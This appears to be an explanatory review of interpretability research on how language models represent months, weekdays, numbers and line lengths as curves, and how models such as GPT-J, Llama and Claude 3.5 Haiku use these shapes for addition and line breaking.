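Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced the pattern to the text that models learn from. They measured how often pairs of words occur near each other in Wikipedia, compared with what chance would give:

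log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. For two months, this quantity depends mostly on the time between them, so the matrix is nearly circulant. Earlier work showed that word2vec, a 2013 program that learns one vector per word, approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of this kind of matrix. Karkada and colleagues used that result to predict the shape of the month circle, and the prediction matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them, and this curve also appeared.

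The word vectors illustrate the warning about PCA plots. The months form a circle in these vectors, even though the vectors are only a lookup table and cannot compute the answer to a question about months.

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on months appearing near one another by setting all the month–month entries in the matrix to the value expected by chance. Vectors of 1,000 numbers still placed the months in order around a circle. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to recover the order. The circle appeared when they used only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine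 Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry, recovering the month circle as a special case and a sphere for the positions of objects in the sky.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the circle without a language model. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text, and PCA on the table's columns for the twelve months gave a circle. They then trained a small network to compress each row of 10,000 entries into 1,000 numbers and rebuild it, and the directions it learned for the months also formed a circle.

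Overlap between directions can help the network when words tend to occur together, whereas the usual picture of superposition treats overlap as noise that the network has to remove. A text that mentions December probably also mentions Christmas, so the reconstruction improves when some of December's signal spills over onto "Christmas". In wider networks, which had room to keep the months apart, the months' directions moved towards right angles and the circle disappeared.

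Prieto and colleagues also produced shapes that correlations cannot explain. They trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, using data in which every pair of cities was equally common. The network's representations of the cities formed a map. Keeping only the map's coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%, so the network needs the coordinates to do this task. A recognisable shape can therefore come from statistics or from computation, and telling which requires checking the training data and intervening on the model.

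### What distance along the curve measures

If the order of the days or years along a curve is meaningful, the distances might be too. Modell and colleagues set out conditions under which they are. They describe a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates and the number of days separating them around the year. They assume, first, that each value has its own direction in activation space and that the direction changes continuously with the value. Their second assumption is that, for values a small distance d apart, cosine similarity depends only on d and falls as d grows:

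cosine similarity ≈ 1 − c·d²

for some positive constant c. For two vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity), which here is 2c·d². A small step of length d in the concept is therefore a step of length √(2c)·d in activation space. Any path is a chain of small steps, so

length along the manifold = √(2c) × length in the concept

Because the second assumption covers only nearby values, the result can hold even when the similarity between distant values follows no neat rule.

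To test this, Modell and colleagues estimated geodesic distances from nearest-neighbour links. For dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, these distances correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Colours followed the order of the colour wheel, but their distances matched it less well.

Years in GPT-2 lay along the curve in almost perfect chronological order, but recent years were too far apart for the distances to match the number of years between them. The researchers then replaced the year with log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation reached 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. A model may plausibly distinguish recent years more finely, but the researchers chose this scale after the plain one had failed, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than a successful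 prediction would be. The method is also fragile, because a single false link between distant parts of the curve can ruin the estimates, and researchers often have to remove such links by hand.

### Comparing rival shapes

Modell and colleagues checked one proposed distance at a time. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to rank several. In supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS), the researcher expresses each candidate shape as a rule for the distance between two labels. If a year has length 1, then 1 January and 31 December are almost 1 apart on a line but almost 0 apart on a circle. SMDS then looks for a linear map W from activations to three dimensions that reproduces those distances, by minimising

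loss = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

where xᵢ and xⱼ are two activations and dᵢⱼ is the distance that the shape prescribes for their labels. The remaining mismatch on activations that played no part in the fitting, called stress, gives each shape a score.

Tiblias and colleagues compared how well seven shapes fitted the representations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on short reasoning problems about time. Each problem described three people and asked which one met a condition. When the problem asked who did something first, a circle generally fitted the dates best. When it asked who was born in a particular season, the same kind of description produced separate clusters at the last token of the prompt. The shape therefore depends on the task as well as the concept. Durations fitted a line with a logarithmic scale, on which a day and a week are about as far apart as a week and a month. However,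 the durations in the test problems were themselves spaced roughly logarithmically, which may have produced this result.

To check whether the models used these subspaces, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the subspaces in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy fell even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the information there, but noise would disrupt a circle and a set of clusters equally well, so the test can't distinguish between these shapes. The stress scores were also often so close that the researchers needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate the best shape from the runners-up, and SMDS can only test shapes that someone has proposed.

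### A ring or seven points

It remains unclear whether positions between the days on the weekday circle represent anything. Engels and colleagues thought they might. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the angle were a continuous measure of time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this in Llama 3.1 8B with explicit clock times. The activations shifted in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation due to clock time lay outside the plane of the circle.

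The researchers then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and changed the activation at "Wednesday". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle shifted the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane, which separates early from late times, shifted it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day, but apparently not as an angle on the weekday circle.

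Sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. Their activations stayed near the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days, and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain.

In ordinary web text, activations for the days of the week form seven distinct clusters once shifts caused by context are removed. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions, which removes any shift common to all the days. The scatter among activations for the same day, which had at first suggested many intermediate cases, fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. Moving an activation along the circle in an early layer also changed the output in steps, although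 *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had found smooth changes in layers close to the output.

Seven clusters are compatible with the theory of Modell and colleagues, under which a concept with seven values gives seven points, and a concept gives a loop only if its values form one. But the clusters are evidence against treating the curve that researchers draw through those points as part of the representation. This objection may be unusually easy to make for weekdays, because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

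## Numbers on a helix and how a model adds

To answer "two days from Monday", a model has to combine two quantities, but the experiments on the weekday circle show only that the circle affects the answer. Researchers have traced the combining step most closely in studies of addition. Models also represent whole numbers on circles, and these circles seem to play a larger part in the computation than the weekday circle does.

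### One number on several circles

A model could store whole numbers along a line, like the marks on a ruler. Models do this to some extent, but they also store remainders. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 17, which leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 2, a remainder of 2 after division by 5, and so on. Each remainder is a position on a circle. On the circle with period T, the number n has the coordinates

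(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

and these coordinates are called Fourier features.

| Circle | Position of 17 | Angle | Distance from 17 to 18 if the radius is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mod 2 | 1 | 180° | 2 |
| mod 5 | 2 | 144° | 1.18 |
| mod 10 | 7 | 252° | 0.62 |
| mod 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 0.06 |

The mod-100 circle alone could identify any number from 0 to 99, but 17 and 18 nearly coincide on it, so a small error would confuse them. The smaller circles keep neighbours well apart but give 17 and 27 the same position. Together, the circles can identify a number even if each is imprecise.

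Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found this division of labour in GPT-2 XL, which they had fine-tuned to add numbers up to 260. The model got 99.7% of new problems right. Some layers favoured all answers of about the right size, which requires slow waves with long periods. Others favoured all answers with the right remainder, which requires fast waves with periods of about 10 or less. Filtering the slow waves out of the MLPs cut accuracy to 36%, and the wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Filtering the fast waves out of the attention layers cut accuracy to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6.

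The number embeddings that a model learns from ordinary text seem to help it add exactly. A small GPT-2 trained on addition from scratch reached 54% accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the embeddings of a pretrained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

### A spike is not yet a usable code

To look for Fourier features, researchers usually take the embeddings of consecutive numbers and measure how strongly they repeat at each period. A peak at a particular period, such as 10, is called a Fourier spike. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read off a number's remainder.

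The size of the spike at period T depends only on how far apart the *average* embeddings for the different remainders are. If there is no spike, the averages coincide and a linear probe can do no better than chance. But the averages can differ while the individual numbers overlap. Suppose that a one-dimensional embedding is

e(n) = A × (n mod 2) + B × (n/2, rounded down)

With A = 1 and B = 0, every even number lies at 0 and every odd number at 1, so a cut-off at 0.5 separates them. With B = 100, the even numbers lie at 0, 100, 200 and so on, and the odd numbers at 1, 101, 201 and so on. The even and odd averages still differ by 1, so the spike at period 2 is unchanged, but no single cut-off separates odd from even.

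This also happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They scored linear probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The probe for a number's remainder after division by 10 scored 85 on a transformer and near 0 on an LSTM, an older kind of network, although the LSTM had the larger spike. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the text has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

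The researchers then replaced every number in the transformer's training text with one drawn at random, keeping the overall frequencies. The spikes remained, but the probe fell to chance. The probe for division by 10 scored 29 when they moved whole sequences of numbers into unrelated texts, and 45 when they allowed only one number in each training sequence. The spikes therefore depend only on the frequencies of numbers, while a usable code also depends on the words and other numbers around them.

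The periods come from the base in which numbers are written. Models trained only on addition in base 15 learned readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

These results undermine claims that rest on spikes alone. They don't undermine the filtering experiments on GPT-2 XL, which changed the model's answers.

### From circles to a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) combined the circles and the line into a helix. They tested three models on all 10,000 problems a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 6.9B 77.2%. They mostly analyzed GPT-J, an open model from 2021 whose MLPs are simpler than Llama's.

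They proposed that the activation at the token for a is approximately

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), …, sin(2πa/100)]

The list in brackets has nine entries: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, fitted by linear regression, places the shape in activation space. With a single circle, the entry a lifts each turn above the previous one, as in a spiral staircase. If that circle has period 10, the numbers 7 and 17 are at the same angle but at different heights. With four circles, the shape has too many dimensions to draw, but it is still called a helix. Other researchers have since used it as a training target.

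To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with helix(a) for the correct number. They measured how much this raised the correct answer's score and compared the increase with those from other replacements. The table gives the effect at the best layer.

| Problem | Real activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine PCA directions | Polynomial |
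|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real activation, more than nine PCA directions. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The original helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit. The circles alone did almost as well as the full helix, which suggests that the linear term matters less than the name "helix" implies. For multiplication and division, PCA did better than the helix, so GPT-J must represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

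### Adding by turning a dial

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the mod-10 circle, 17 is at 252° and 28 is at 288°. The angles add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the mod-100 circle, 17 is at 61.2° and 28 is at 100.8°, which add up to 162°, the position of 45. This is the "Clock" algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in a small network trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as hours do.

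Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into helix(a + b).
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn helix(a + b) into scores for the possible answers.

The evidence comes from swapping in the outputs of individual parts of the model. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the effect of all of them, and 11 of the 28 MLPs accounted for 95%. When the researchers fixed all but about 1% of the MLP neurons (entries in the MLP's expanded vector) at their average values, the model still solved 80% of the problems. When they replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with values from a helix-like formula, the model kept about 75% of that performance.

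The third step is the weak point. To add two angles, a network has to compute something like

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J multiplies these terms. They showed that two helices go in and one comes out, but not how. The helix for the sum also matched Llama's activations less well, and they suspect that Llama uses additional methods.

Findings may also conflict on which parts of a model handle remainders. The attention layers mainly did so in GPT-2 XL, while the MLPs seem to in GPT-J. The studies used different tests, and one of the models had been fine-tuned for addition, so the difference may come from the models or the methods. Some late attention heads in GPT-J pass on a sum that earlier MLPs have computed, which could make attention look more important than it is.

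A model could add numbers without a helix by adding their positions along a line, but the line would have to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99. The line explained 99.7% of the variance, but for sums up to 100, adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

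### August plus six

Llama 3.1 8B also represents the months on a circle, an arrangement that the statistics of text alone can produce. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that to get the month six months after August, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than turning halfway round the circle.

Llama's mistakes suggest that it doesn't answer month questions by moving around a circle. It answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was higher. On a circle, moving past December should be no harder than moving past June.

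To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method learns a small subspace, here of up to 16 dimensions, where swapping that part of the activation between prompts changes the answer in a predicted way. For example, putting the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month, day or hour, or the number to add, gave the predicted answer 93 to 99% of the time. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but the researchers could swap the result instead. A circle for the answer became readable at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, too late to have produced the result.

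The researchers then swapped activations between tasks. Moving the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made Llama answer "February". Moving the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps from month questions into addition problems gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never made the model name a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers after the swap, so Llama had not yet reduced 15 to 3. Even when Llama had answered a month question wrongly, the swap produced the right sum 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the correct month.

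Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP, do most of this MLP's work. Feucht and colleagues chose them because their outputs lie largely in the subspace for the result of an addition. They tested them by setting either these neurons or all the others in the same MLP to zero:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
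| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Accuracy stayed above chance without the 28 neurons, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For the question "four hours after 18:00", each neuron in the period-5 group adds a vector in the plane of the mod-5 circle, and the sum of these vectors points roughly to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Removing only the two period-2 neurons shifted probability towards neighbouring answers, which have the wrong parity.

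These neurons may also help with the step missing from the Clock account. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the activation. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons took the starting hour mainly from one reading and the number to add mainly from the other. The formula for adding angles needs products of this kind. On plain sums such as 6 + 8, however, all 28 mixed both numbers in both readings.

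For the steering test, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the circles on plain addition only, then used them on the other tasks to move the activation to the position of a different sum. For example, "four months after March" has the sum 7, so moving it to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, probability shifted to the intended answers, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Results also varied between prompts, and steering largely failed for "three months after January" but mostly worked for "seven months after January". The swaps between tasks are better evidence because a push this strong can have effects that don't occur in normal use.

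The weekday results are also harder to interpret, because some experiments fit best if Monday is 5 and others if Saturday is 0. Feucht and colleagues write that they do not understand how Llama numbers the days.

The study separates structure in a representation from structure in a computation. The month circle at the token "August" only supplies an input to the addition, which takes place on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. These periods don't come from the twelve-month year, and Llama uses the same circles for hours and plain numbers. The researchers tested one model, only on questions that count forwards, and didn't study how 14 becomes February.

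### Errors at the carry

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder task, in which Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes numbers one digit at a time from the left, so it needs the carry from the columns on the right before it has written their digits.

Take 123 + 392 + 136 = 651. The hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens column to 14 and the units column to 11. Wen and colleagues define the "carry potential" for the hundreds column as

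14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives the carry, 1, and 5 + 1 = 6 is the correct first digit. They propose that the model estimates this potential with some error and then rounds down. Mistakes should then be common when the potential is close to a whole number. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best-fitting value, a potential of 0.98 leads to a wrong carry about a third of the time, while 1.51 almost never does.

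The error rate followed this pattern, peaking near whole numbers and reaching its lowest point halfway between them, and the fitted curve explained 80% of the variation. "Noise" here means whatever makes the estimate differ from the true potential. The term is loose, since the same input always produces the same activations.

Probes on the last layer could read the sum of the current column with 98.6% accuracy. Wen and colleagues combined this probe with one for the carry potential and replaced a digit when the two probes contradicted it, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a variant that replaced digits more readily, supplying the true carry gave 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum gave only 90.5%. This is good evidence that the carry is the main difficulty.

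Their steering experiment is less convincing. They pushed last-layer activations from the average for one digit towards the average for the next, and the output changed to match. Cases near the boundary needed smaller pushes. But in the last layer, such a push would probably change the digit even if the model had not computed a carry potential.

This account appears to conflict with Kantamneni and Tegmark's findings on GPT-J, but they could both be right because the two models' tasks differ. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was off by exactly 10 in more than 70% of cases, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that carrying was to blame. But GPT-J handles each number in their problems as a single token, so it never has to write one digit before working out the next.

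### One algorithm or many rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Each heuristic is a simple rule that one or more neurons implement. In 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all answers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Each rule adds a little to the correct answer's score, and together they raise it above the scores of other answers.

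In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91% of them to a predefined type of rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

Part of the dispute is over how to describe the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues would describe a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 4 as applying a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as part of a mod-10 circle. Similarly, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 resembles a piece of a wave with a long period. Both groups found that a small share of the neurons is enough for addition.

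The main disagreement is about whether the neurons work together as a system or contribute to the answer independently. The removal experiments can't settle this, because removing the neurons that respond to a problem should reduce accuracy in either case. The arrows in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B are evidence for a system, since we wouldn't expect unrelated rules to add up to the correct angle on each circle. But steering those circles worked for some prompts and failed for others, as we would expect if part of the answer came from separate rules.

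For addition, the evidence now favours a shared mechanism built on circles, with other neurons contributing in ways that nobody has fully described. The heuristics account still explains multiplication and division better. The helix fits those tasks poorly, and about 45% of the neurons important for each operation in Llama 3 8B are important only for that operation.

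## How Claude 3.5 Haiku knows when to break a line

Researchers have only partly explained how language models do addition. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives a fuller account of a different task, deciding where a line of text should end. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024.

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and a new line starts whenever the next word would run past it. A model that learns from such text has to predict the line break, because it is a token like any other. People can see the right-hand margin, but the model receives only a sequence of token numbers, which don't include each token's length in characters or the line width.

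Suppose lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 44 characters, and the next word would take up 8, including the space before it. Only 50 − 44 = 6 characters are left, so the next token should be a line break. If the next word took up only 4 characters, the next token would be that word. The model therefore needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width, the difference between them, and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

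To test Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put in new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

### Adding up token lengths

A token's embedding already reflects its length, so the model has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. In principle, one attention head could do this. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.1 to each token on the current line and the remaining weight to the line break before them. The line break contributes nothing, and each token contributes a vector in a fixed direction whose length is the token's character count. If nine tokens make up the 44 characters, the head adds a vector of length 0.1 × 44 = 4.4. After ten tokens, no weight is left for the line break, and the method fails.

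Several heads share the work of counting the characters in a line, each making a rough estimate. One head in the first layer attends only to the last line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the line break, the line must be short, so its output points towards counts of 5 to 20 characters. Once its attention has left the line break, the line probably has about eight tokens or more, so its output points towards a count of about 40, adjusted down if the tokens it attends to are short and up if they are long.

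Other heads follow the same pattern with different cut-offs. Together, five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The MLPs affect the count only about a quarter as much as attention does.

Each first-layer head moves the activation along an almost straight line, but the sum of their outputs is a curve. If one head's output changes only between 1 and 20 characters, and another's changes in a different direction only between 20 and 40, their sum follows a path with a corner at 20. With several heads whose ranges overlap, the corners become a smooth bend.

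### One curve, ten features

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's early activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six directions captured 95% of the variance. The averages form a curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of one. The curve resembles a helix in the first three directions and twists further in the other three.

A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. It could score that high whether Haiku stores the count along a straight line or along a curve that rises steadily in one direction while winding through five others.

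Gurnee and colleagues first found a family of ten features that track the number of characters in the line. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns its directions from several layers at once. One feature responds when the line has about 35 to 55 characters, another at 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. The researchers compare the features to place cells, neurons in mammals that fire when the animal is at a particular spot.

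Two or three of these features are active at a time, and combining their directions reproduces the curve with only slight kinks, so the features and the curve describe the same object. Crosscoders of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, so the division into ten features doesn't seem arbitrary. However, a few features also responded to the line width.

The curve is the simpler description, but the researchers would probably not have found it without the features. They first used only probes and patching and made little progress, because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of position in the line and line width. They also had not expected the model to store the width only at line-break tokens.

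### Why the curve ripples

A model could store the count in simpler ways. It could give each of the 150 counts its own dimension. That would take 150 dimensions, and 44 would be no more similar to 45 than to 140, so a slight miscount would change the vector as much as a large one. Or it could store the count as a distance along one direction. With equal steps, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale each activation before passing it to a layer, which removes much of the information in a vector's length.

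On a circle, all the vectors have the same length and neighbouring counts have similar directions. But 150 counts spread around one circle are only 2.4 degrees apart, and, as with whole numbers, a second, faster circle helps to separate neighbours. As an illustration, take one circle with a period of 150 characters and another, of equal radius, with a period of 30. The cosine similarity between two counts that are d characters apart is then

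s(d) = ½ cos(2πd/150) + ½ cos(2πd/30)

| Characters apart | Slow circle alone | Both circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.81 | −0.10 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

With both circles, similarity falls much faster, but it rises again at 30. Haiku's vectors show the same rebound, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. As the gap between two counts grows, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero, then becomes positive again. In a plot with fewer dimensions, the faster waves appear as ripples in the curve.

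Gurnee and colleagues argue that such ripples are the best a model can do with few dimensions. They start from an ideal pattern in which each count resembles its neighbours and is unrelated to all the others. This pattern needs about as many dimensions as there are counts. The best five-dimensional approximation keeps only the slowest waves, for the same mathematical reason that the weekdays lie on a circle, and it also has ripples. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a similar rippled curve.

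This argument assumes that the model needs the ideal pattern. As with the weekday circle, the shape alone also doesn't show that Haiku uses it to compute. Better evidence comes from Haiku's attention heads.

### Comparing the count with the line width

At the line-break tokens, Haiku represents the line width on a similar curve. An attention head compares the two curves to estimate the remaining space. The current token's query encodes the count, i, and the line break's key encodes the width, k.

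If the model stored both the character count and the line width along a single direction, the attention head could only multiply them. For 44 characters on a 50-character line, the product is 2,200. On a 60-character line it is 2,640, higher even though the end of the line is further away, so no single threshold on this score would work for every width.

On circles, the head's matrices can rotate the count before comparing it with the width. In the two-circle illustration, moving the count forward by six characters means turning the slow circle by 14.4 degrees and the fast one by 72. This moves 44 onto 50, and the score becomes

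s(k − i − 6)

which is highest when exactly six characters are left. The same rotation moves 74 onto 80, so a single head can work at any width.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Haiku that compare the current line's count with the line width, and named them boundary heads. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths match best when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key matrices raise the similarity of the best matches to almost 1 and match each count to a slightly larger width. Gurnee and colleagues say the head "twists" one curve to line it up with the other. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern. Because of this alignment, the boundary head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

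One boundary head isn't enough, because its output is similar for some very different amounts of space, such as 5 and 17 characters. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads, and each head in a set has a different rotation. One head's output changes most when 10 to 20 characters are left, and another's when 5 to 15 are left. The sum of the heads' outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with the amounts of space spread evenly along it. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there had to be others, which is good support for their account.

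The paper does not establish how Haiku determines the line width. Most lines end a few characters short of the limit, so the model might use the length of the longest line so far or some average of recent ones.

### Deciding whether the word fits

About 90% of the way through the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary along directions that are nearly at right angles. On a graph with remaining space on the horizontal axis and word length on the vertical axis, the example line, with 6 characters left and a word of 8, is at (6, 8). The line should break at any point above the diagonal, where the word is longer than the remaining space, so a straight boundary is enough to make the decision. If the model added both quantities along one direction, it would have only their sum and could not distinguish 6 characters left and a word of 8 from 8 characters left and a word of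 6.

Gurnee and colleagues computed such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it should not, the boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the method, which assumes that Haiku has correctly guessed the next word. But this part of the account is the least complete, because words made of several tokens must need some further mechanism.

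### Changing the count and fooling the counter

The main test prompt has lines of 50 characters and stops after "also called", 42 characters into a line. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Haiku correctly predicts a line break, with a probability of 0.79.

To make the model act as if the line had a different length, c, they changed its early activations:

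h → h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here μ₄₂ and μ_c are the average activations for lines of 42 and c characters. Changing only the part inside the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku predicted a line break. A similar swap in the two-dimensional subspace for the space remaining on the line also changed the prediction. When the researchers deleted the count subspace from one early layer across many texts, prediction became much worse only where the next token was a line break, so the subspace seems to do little besides help predict line breaks.

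The researchers also used the mechanism to design what they call visual illusions. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, also attend to "@@". In files that record changes to source code, "@@" marks a place where restarting the count makes sense. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, the same heads attended to it and Haiku no longer favoured the line break as it had before.

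The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters to see whether any odd insertion would have this effect. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break but left it as the top prediction. A few disrupted it severely, and most of these, such as ">>", "}}" and "||", occur in code or as separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. The illusion also appeared when the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Its choice seemed to depend on the length of the text after the "@@".

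The insertions are a more demanding test than the swaps because they change only the input, without directly editing the activations. However, the test used only one prompt for all 180 pairs, and unusual characters could also disturb a prediction in other ways.

Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* links the counting curve to line breaking with evidence from training. A small transformer trained to break lines at one fixed width became accurate at the same stage of training as a counting curve appeared. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training, but did more and more harm as the curve formed.

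### Attempts to find the curve in open models

Only Anthropic can look inside Haiku, so others have searched for the counting curve in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers the most models. The company's researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes at every layer to predict the character count.

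| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe for the count (R²) | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Pythia 160M | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% (range for Gemma 3 models) | 0.49 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for GPT-2 models) | 0.36 | 6 |

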